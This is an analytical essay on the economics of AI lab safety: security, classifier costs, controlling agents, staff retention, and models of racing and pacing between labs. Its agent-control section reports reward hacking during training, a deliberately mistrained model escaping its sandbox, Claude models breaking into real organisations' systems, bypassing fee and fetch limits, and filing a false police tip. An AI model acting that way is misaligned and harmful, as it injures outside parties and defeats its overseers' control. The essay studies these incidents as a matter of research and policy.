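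A lab's most valuable property is its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who stole them could run the model without paying for training and without the lab's filters. Protecting the weights therefore serves both the lab and the public, and a lab would have reason to do it even if no law required it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how much work this can take. In early April 2026, the security team began a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defences. The company's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the usual access controls were no longer adequate for the company's own use of agents. Staff reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved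 to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

Anthropic didn't give a cost for this work. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year and the work took three months, the engineers' pay would come to about $19 million. That belongs in *c*, the cost of the measure. Pausing the features belongs in *d*, the cost of delay, and could easily have cost more.

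The effort didn't close every gap. In October the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed that they had gained limited access (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents saw meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and internal messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that the company shut off the access the same day, and that the agents didn't reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

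If that account is right, the assets that would be most expensive to lose were also the best protected, as one would expect from a company protecting its own interests. But Cathedral's agents got in through third-party software, as Abdullahi (2026) notes in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. A lab that spends heavily on its own defences can still depend on those of its suppliers. Earlier in the year, a group of outsiders reached Mythos itself while Anthropic was restricting access to it, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them had links to an Anthropic vendor.

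A competitor can also take much of a model's value without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. The three labs allegedly collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

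By October, new defences had reduced the data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The defences also sometimes block honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts these wrongful blocks at fewer than one in a thousand, but adds that Anthropic may still charge the customer for a blocked request.

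Protection against copying has the clearest private return of the measures in this group, because copying lets a rival approach the same capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. Anthropic also sees a public benefit, since labs have released copied models without comparable safeguards against uses such as biological weapons. This argument is serious, but Anthropic is the company that gains most from stopping copying. Protection hurts people who would have used a cheaper copy for harmless purposes, which reduces *s*, the benefit to everyone else.

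Blocking distillation is also probably worth more to each American lab when the others do it, whereas most advantages shrink once rivals copy them. If only one lab blocks it, copiers can turn to another lab's model and still produce a cheap competitor. Anthropic accuses the Chinese lab Zhipu of having copied hacking abilities from "leading US models", so copiers may already be using more than one.

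### Filters that have become cheaper

Anthropic has published better cost figures for its filters than for its security work. The filters, called "constitutional classifiers", are separate models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous material such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The developers generate training examples for them from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow.

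The first prototype held up well against attackers, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. The research paper of the same name (2025) tested an improved version built on a smaller model. This version added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run Claude. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

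The next version runs a very cheap check on every exchange and a more expensive one only on those the first check flags as suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs and finds that this two-stage design was both the most robust and the cheapest to run. In its first week of real use, it refused 0.05 percent of traffic. Taken at face value, the two studies' figures show a drop from 3,800 wrongful refusals per million conversations to at most 500 per million requests, though the studies didn't measure quite the same thing.

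The published abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a 40-fold reduction in computing cost compared with one of the newer designs. Because the comparison is not with the 2025 system, it would be wrong to divide that system's 23.7 percent overhead by 40. Still, the cost of filtering is clearly falling. A lab that spends $1 billion a year on answering requests would pay $237 million for a filter with the 2025 overhead, but $10 million if the overhead fell to 1 percent.

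Making a filter cheaper lowers *c* but leaves *r*, the retained benefit, the same, so whether this helps the filter pass the test depends on whether the filter saves the lab anything. The invented fraud filter saved the lab 10, so a 40-fold reduction in cost would turn its net loss of 20 into a gain of about 9. A real fraud filter might not get that cheap, because a fraudulent email can look just like an ordinary payment request, and people may have to review the doubtful cases.

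The filter against biological weapons brings in almost no revenue, so it loses money whatever it costs. But a lab can bear a loss of $10 million much more easily than one of $237 million. If the filter is a duty, as the prerequisite reading of Porter and Kramer implies, then engineers who make it cheaper have done something useful even though it still fails the profit test, because they have reduced what a less scrupulous manager would gain by switching it off.

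This looks like the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, with innovation lowering the cost of preventing harm. It also means any verdict on a filter goes out of date quickly, so a lab that rejected classifiers in early 2025 because of the overhead would need to redo the calculation.

### Agents that do only what they were asked

Labs themselves use agents heavily to write code and run experiments, and they test new agents on thousands of tasks. When an agent goes wrong during this work, the lab can lose staff time and computing power even if no customer hears about it.

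Much of the trouble starts in training, where agents learn partly by practising tasks that a computer scores automatically. If the scoring has a flaw, a model can learn to earn points without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer. By spring its engineers were producing practice tasks faster than its systems could check them, so in April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for faults, and returned them to training only after fixing them.

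Checking training tasks for flaws closely resembles Wal-Mart's cutting of surplus packaging. A lab that trains a model on broken tasks pays for computing power that teaches the model nothing useful, or teaches it to cheat. Checking the tasks reduces that waste and also seems to make the model safer. Anthropic tested the effect on safety by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its isolated test environment and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not behave as badly.

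A lab can also lose money cleaning up after an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security exercises (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside security tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. It later found a fourth incident in test runs that the July search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, for an initial eight weeks.

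Checking beforehand that a test environment has no internet connection is cheap by comparison. If the checks cost $1 million a year and a pause in training costs $30 million, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one pause every 30 years.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and thought these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

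On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online police form to send Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them in October.

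Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. The suspension has a less obvious drawback, because a lab learns less about how an agent behaves on the web if it can't test the agent there.

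Most of these clean-up costs exist because Anthropic chose to look for incidents, disclose them and stop work. A lab that never searched its records would have avoided the expense, at least until someone else traced a break-in to it. Prevention therefore saves the most money for labs that already take incidents seriously, and the value-chain route gives a careless lab much less reason to change. One lab's disclosure can also prompt another to investigate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic began its July review because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident.

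### Keeping people who care about safety

Few people know how to train the most capable models, and some of them care a great deal about how safely their employer does it. If they leave because a lab neglects safety, the lab loses their work and has to pay to recruit replacements.

The best-known case is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic, a competitor, to do similar work.

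One prominent resignation can't show how many researchers choose an employer because of safety, since they also move for money, shares, colleagues or projects. Anthropic says that many of its employees recently signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. The letter is evidence that the signers care about safety, but not that they would leave if the company neglected it.

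A lab could at least work out how many departures a safety measure would have to prevent to break even. If losing a researcher costs $2 million, a measure that costs $20 million a year and saves nothing else has to prevent ten departures a year. Checking whether it does is difficult. A lab can test a filter on a random half of its traffic, but all its staff work for the same employer, so it has no comparison group. It would have to rely on exit interviews and on the reasons candidates give for accepting or declining offers, and people are not always frank about how much money influenced them.

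Even if a safety measure does help a lab hire researchers, the advantage might not last. If every lab gave its safety researchers the computing power they wanted, none would have an advantage in hiring them. When a researcher moves between labs, the second lab's gain is also largely the first lab's loss, just as when a wellness programme attracts healthy workers from other employers. The labs might still draw more people into the field from universities, and that benefit would remain.

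### Savings that depend on the law

Some of these savings would exist even without courts or regulators. Others exist only because someone can fine or sue the lab, and they can disappear when the law changes or when a victim can't prove who was responsible.

| Measure | What it saves without any law | What it saves only because of fines or lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights and business systems | Sales lost to copiers, staff time after a break-in | Penalties and damages over customers' or employees' data |
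| Filters on dangerous requests | Staff time spent investigating abuse | Damages to victims of misuse |
| Control of the lab's own agents | Wasted training, paused work, searches of old records | Claims by outsiders whose systems the agents enter |
| Keeping safety-minded staff | Recruitment and lost work | Very little |

Security and control of agents lower a lab's own costs the most, so labs are most likely to keep these measures without outside pressure. Filters lower those costs the least, because the lab doesn't bear a fraud victim's loss unless the law makes it pay. Liability can move such losses onto the lab, but the lab then saves money by preventing the harms that lead to successful claims, which may not be the worst ones.

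### Why a lab may still spend too little

Even when a safety measure would save money on average, a manager may not see the saving. The July break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who watched a thousand runs would most likely have concluded that the environment was safe.

When losses are larger and rarer, a manager can misjudge a safety measure for years without finding out. Suppose a lab has a 2 percent chance each year of a theft that would cost it $2 billion, and a security programme costing $20 million a year would halve that risk. The programme would save an average of $20 million a year, which equals its cost. If the risk were 4 percent, it would save $40 million a year, twice its cost. Yet even at 4 percent, a lab without the programme has about an 82 percent chance of going five years without a theft. A manager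 who cut the programme would probably look prudent, and might have moved to another job before a theft happened.

Losses are also hard to trace. Neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had entered knew about the break-ins until the July review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic took more than six months to find the fourth incident, which dated from January. A company that notices a break-in may not know that an AI lab's test caused it. Prevented losses are even harder to trace. Anthropic suspects that its work on training tasks prevented worse incidents, but a lab can't record a break-in that didn't happen as a saving in its accounts.

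Some losses fall on people outside the lab. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes one July case in which Claude's code took credentials from a security company, and another in which a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. Anthropic found that a third model had downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic paid for its own investigation, but the companies had to deal with the damage to their systems. In October's cases, a state agency did not receive a fee for its data, and a police department had to answer questions about a murder tip that no witness had sent.

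Anthropic's own spending in the spring of 2026 fits this pattern. The company moved 150 engineers and delayed new products to protect its weights, its customers' data and its infrastructure, all of which it stood to lose. By its own account, that work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and its models went on to harm other companies during evaluations. This may have been an honest oversight, since few people had expected a test to reach the open internet, but a lab is more likely to overlook such risks when it has less to lose from them itself.

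## What does a race do to the advantage from safety?

A catastrophe is the extreme case of a harm that falls mostly on people outside the lab. Preventing one also tends to take time, which competitors can use to get ahead.

### How much of a catastrophe falls on the lab?

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would destroy the lab and do $100 trillion of damage in all. A safety measure costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of that catastrophe by one in a thousand. (All these figures are invented.)

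The measure is worth $100 billion to society, a thousandth of the total damage, but only $1 billion to the lab, a thousandth of what the lab could lose. In billions of dollars, the retained benefit (*r*) is 1, the benefit to everyone else (*s*) is 99, and the cost (*c*) is 3. Society comes out $97 billion ahead, but the lab loses $2 billion.

A worse catastrophe widens the gap. If the damage were $1,000 trillion, the measure would be worth ten times as much to society and still only $1 billion to the lab, because a company can't lose more than it has. The lab's executives might die in the catastrophe too, which gives them a personal reason to prevent it, but that reason doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

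A lab also keeps only part of the good that AI does, which has the opposite effect on its incentives. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model a company deciding when to release a technology that may turn out to be unsafe. They find that, for a company with no competitors, private and social incentives match when two ratios are equal: the harm to others divided by the company's own liability, and the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit. In the invented example, others bear $99 of harm for every $1 the lab bears, so the lab would choose the right release date only if its customers gained $99 for every $1 of its profit.

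### What a delay gives to rivals

The calculation so far leaves out competition. Competition adds racing pressure, the incentive to move faster because the lab that arrives first wins customers, investment or lasting leadership. This pressure matters most for safety measures that delay a release, such as long tests.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model of the problem, showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) builds on that work and focuses on the safety tax, which is the performance, money or time a lab gives up to make a model safer.

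In their model, each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A lab with better performance is more likely to win, but a disaster hurts every lab. The two outputs are

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly each output grows with spending. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means nine chances in ten of avoiding one. *θ* measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more powerful, and a high *θ* means a large safety tax.

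Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and a lab doubles its spending on performance and on safety. Its safety odds improve by 41 percent if *θ* is 0, don't change if *θ* is 1, and fall by 29 percent if *θ* is 2. A growing safety budget is therefore poor evidence that a lab is becoming safer.

When customers insist on safety, *θ* can be close to zero or even negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. The product route to shared value works best in these cases.

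Jensen and colleagues also find that a lab with a big enough cost advantage can reduce the risk of disaster as far as it wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can shift its attention from performance to safety. A small advantage can raise that risk if it makes two labs more evenly matched, because close rivals have the most to gain from skimping on safety.

### Three labs in a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race quantitatively over a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each lab chooses once, for the whole period, what share goes to research on stronger models.

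A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. The danger rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as the labs learn more about safety. Slowing down gives the labs more time to learn but leaves them exposed to each dangerous model for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure.

If the labs survive, each keeps a business of a certain value, and one also wins the prize of commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three arrive at the same time.

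When the labs race, each puts half its computing power into research and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the takeoff period lasts 69 months. Gan chooses the rule that maximises the labs' combined value, so the slower pace is in their interest even without counting the public's losses.

To see why they race anyway, consider one more month of delay. Let *V* be the amount by which the danger, added up over the whole period, falls if every lab takes an extra month. At racing speed *V* is 8.3 percent, enough to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent. Under a common rule, the only cost of the month is that the labs receive their money later. Gan sets this cost, *δ*, at 0.25 percent a month, so the labs should accept the delay whenever

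*V* ≥ *δ*.

For one of *N* labs acting alone, the calculation changes in two places. Slowing one lab removes only its own part of the danger, so the benefit is *V*/*N*. The lab also gives its rivals a month's head start, which costs it *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N*. Here *κ* measures how much each month of lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for accepting the delay:

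*V* ≥ *Nδ* + *κπ*(*N* − 1).

With three labs, a *κ* of 7.5 percent and a *π* of one half, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the labs would if they decided together. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 is the ordinary loss from waiting. Another 0.5 arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the other two, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

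### Is the contest or the externality to blame?

These percentages suggest that the contest accounts for nearly all of the problem, but Gan also removes each force separately to see how much the labs slow down. The length of the period in the third row below comes from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
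|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

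The order matters because each force makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much risk for any private gain, including the prize. So neither force accounts for a fixed share of the effect, and a policy that dealt with either one would slow the labs a great deal.

These figures are all illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that labs would put half their computing power into research. That choice is the main reason the contest accounts for so much of the 8.3 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, and the externality becomes the bigger problem.

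Below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race, because the other two losses from waiting are enough to make labs race faster than assumed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume takeoff at full speed, so they should be lower than the figure the model requires, but they are still far below 75 percent.

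### What one careful lab achieves

Gan finds that if one lab adopts the common rule's slow pace and the other two remain free to choose, the rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

Gan's payoff formula also shows what this restraint does to the careful lab. Suppose each lab that survives is worth $100 billion and the prize is worth another $300 billion, which matches the proportions in the model. The expected values, discounted to the start of the period, are roughly these:

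| Case | Careful lab | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | $48 billion | $48 billion |
| One lab slows down | $38 billion | $101 billion |
| All three slow down | $158 billion | $158 billion |

The careful lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. It is less likely to be destroyed, but the lower chance of the prize outweighs that. Its rivals more than double in value because they get the same protection from catastrophe and take over the careful lab's chance of the prize.

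A shorter delay costs less but is still expensive. Three months of testing would lower one lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 28.5 percent, an expected loss of about $14 billion on a $300 billion prize. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay cost the lab $120 million in profit, which could be far too low an estimate if lasting leadership is at stake.

Racing also reduces the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed. But labs respond to the lower danger by going faster, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Making every lab spend more on safety has a similar result, so Gan doesn't expect the audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 to slow the race.

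Gan finds that if every lab immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This conflicts with the usual advice to keep dangerous research secret. Rapid copying would erode an advantage from speed, just as it erodes an advantage from safety. Gan adds that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

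### Do more competitors make it worse?

In Gan's model, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. The share rises because a faster lab can take the prize from more rivals. Part of this result depends on assuming that the industry's total danger at any given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each may do less research as the number of labs grows, though the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

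Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies devote a larger share to speed.

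They also find that when the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, the expected value to a company of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but companies race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The two models differ somewhat on the value of being the first to show restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when one company makes a convincing commitment to safety, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals do the same only if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of each lab's value. Otherwise they speed up. A lab considering a pledge would need to know which situation it was in.

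### When restraint pays

Labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and can't react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two labs change speed at any moment and respond to what the other has done. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to.

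In their model, each lab chooses how fast its capability grows, from zero up to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than the labs' maximum speed. There is no danger while the more capable lab stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both labs face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and that risk can grow as the lab moves further beyond the threshold.

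Until then, a lab's profit rises with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Two labs that advance together therefore both earn more, and if they keep level with the safety threshold, they earn more each year without taking any risk.

The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with the extra growth it brings. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the constant risk that would make a race as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. The table applies their result to invented figures, with *α* at 20 percent a year at full speed, *β* at 10 percent, and a safety threshold that moves half as fast as the labs can.

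| Danger of racing | In the example | What can last as an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies in which neither lab can do better by changing only its own strategy. "Only racing" means that two labs at the safety threshold can't stay there permanently. "Only pacing" means that racing at full speed from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

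The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two labs get by racing together. In the example, racing doubles their speed, which adds 5 percent a year, half of the 10 percent that joint progress is worth. If the danger is smaller than that, a lab would do better to race even if it were sure its rival would cooperate.

The upper limit applies to a lab whose rival will race whatever happens. If this lab slows down, it gives up half of the 20 percent it earns from its own progress, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger is above 10 percent a year. Even then, the lab can hold the danger down only while it is ahead, and the risk returns once its rival catches up and passes the safety threshold.

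In the middle region, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Both labs would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two evenly matched labs are each worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured against their current rate of profit. A lab slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340.

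Each lab can keep pace with the safety threshold as long as the other does, and threaten to race permanently if the other races ahead. If pacing is worth more than racing to both labs, the threat can deter either from starting a race. This gives them a commercial reason for restraint that doesn't depend on customers, savings or law.

Faster progress on safety makes this restraint easier to sustain. If the threshold moves almost as fast as the labs can, they give up little by staying with it. A government or charity that pays for safety research could therefore make pacing more profitable for the labs and their models less dangerous. Greater patience also helps, because the worst risks of a race come later.

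Whether the labs race depends on how much danger their managers believe there is. Five percent a year would be an exceptional risk for any ordinary business, and managers who put it at a tenth of that would race in this example. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only the labs' lost profits, and note that labs that cared about any of society's losses would pace more readily.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

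The threat to resume racing works only if each lab can see what the other is doing, but labs often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a lab reaches a capability and when its rival finds out.

During that delay, a lab can secretly move at full speed while its rival stays at the safety threshold. If the threshold advances at half that speed and the delay is six months, the cheating lab builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can race too once the delay ends, but it never closes the gap. A longer delay makes the lead bigger and cheating more tempting.

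If the danger is below the lower limit, no amount of openness makes pacing last, and if it is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay. Between the limits, pacing can survive a delay only up to a certain length. For the same invented figures, with a constant danger and future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that length at about one year if the danger is 5.5 percent a year and nearly five years if it is 7 percent, so openness matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

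Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR follow their work from inside. The main benefit would be a rival's confidence that it can safely slow down, which a lab would overlook if it compared the cost of this access only with the extra sales it brought.

Earlier research was less favourable to openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which each team makes a single decision. They found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind may drop its precautions to catch up. According to Jensen and colleagues, later work by Emery-Xu and others found that revealing capabilities reduces risk except in very fierce races where neglecting safety almost guarantees victory.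 Openness seems most useful when labs can still slow down in response to what they learn.

### Can a greater danger fail to slow the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that labs will not hold back just because the danger is large. Suppose a rival is about to release a system that has a 20 percent chance of ruining everyone. A lab that releases its own equally risky system first faces the same chance of ruin as it would by waiting, but it may win the prize. Because the expected harm is the same either way, making ruin ten times worse does not change which choice is better for the lab.

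Tan calls the resulting set of cases the "suicide region", where labs go ahead even though they expect to lose on average. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss rises while the labs' behaviour stays the same. Tan also argues that a smaller disaster along the way wouldn't stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about whether waiting changes the danger. In their model, the leading lab can keep the danger down by pausing, at least for a while, and its rival may then pause too. Tan starts with the race already under way, takes the rival's progress as given, and assumes that the second lab to arrive gets almost nothing. The cancellation also depends on both labs' systems being equally dangerous. A lab that believed its rival was much less careful would have even more reason to hurry,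 since arriving first might prevent a worse release.

Choi and his co-authors offer some support for the more hopeful view. In their model, two companies can each release a technology now or test it first, and can withdraw it later if it proves unsafe. Early release wins a larger share of the market. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome passes through three stages:

- At lower levels of risk, both companies may release too early, in a race to the bottom.
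- At higher levels, each would rather let the other go first and learn from the result, so fewer release early than would be best for the companies together.
- When the risk is high enough, neither releases early, whether or not they compete.

This works because an unsafe release harms the company that makes it, and a careful company can avoid that harm by waiting. It applies better to a faulty product that a lab can recall than to a system that escapes human control. For a system that escapes control, Tan's assumption that everyone suffers equally is closer to the truth, although that doesn't settle whether a rival would go ahead regardless.

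### How people behave in a race

Companies may not calculate as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple game. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues reused the game to study AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes the rules in detail.

In each round, two players choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice also earns more immediately, whatever the other player does. The race ends at a random time after at least five rounds, and the player in front wins a prize of 100. But the winner may then lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often they chose the unsafe option. For a player who always chose it, the probability is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on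 the version of the game.

In a planned comparison of the two more dangerous versions, the researchers found no clear difference in how often people chose the unsafe option. In further analysis, they found that unsafe choices were associated with the opponent's previous move, the player's own first move, and whether the player was ahead or behind. Players who fell behind tended to take more risk.

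The experiment differs greatly from the situation of an AI lab. The danger threatened only the winner, so the experiment doesn't test the shared risk that Fudenberg and Koh's argument depends on, and the links with race position came from exploratory analysis. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a lab will slow down just because its managers come to think the danger is greater. A manager who has just seen a rival release a better model may be thinking mainly about the rival.

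### Is the race a zero-sum game?

In 2006 Porter and Kramer offered an approach that "does not treat corporate success and social welfare as a zero-sum game". They were writing about business and society, not rival companies, but five years later they also criticised price competition that leaves companies with slow growth and no clear advantage. An AI race seems to be the sort of contest that creating more total value should help companies escape.

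When all three labs slow down in Gan's model, each becomes more than three times as valuable and the public is much safer. Porter and Kramer were right that business and society can gain together. But no lab can get this gain by acting alone, whereas Nestlé could build its dairy in Moga without another food company's agreement. The prize itself is zero-sum, because raising one lab's chance of winning always lowers another's.

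Fudenberg and Koh's middle region offers a way out of the race if the labs can watch each other. Another way would be to reduce the advantage of arriving first. In Gan's model, halving *κ*, the value of a head start, cuts research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 29 months, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling *κ* raises research to its maximum of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

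A shared-value strategy could lower *κ* if enough customers would wait for a safer model or switch to it when it arrived. A lab that sells mainly to cautious customers might lose little by releasing three months late, provided those customers didn't sign long contracts with whichever lab released first. The strategy would help only with dangers that buyers care about.

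## Has competing on safety paid for the labs that tried it?

Of the AI labs, Anthropic has come closest to trying shared value. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety and a careful company can prosper. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares, which gave outsiders their first detailed look at how the strategy was performing commercially.

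### What the race to the top promises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the aim as showing "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how one careful company is supposed to change the others: they can adopt the safety methods it publishes, they have to match its practices to attract good staff, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry.

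Amodei's main evidence is about hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

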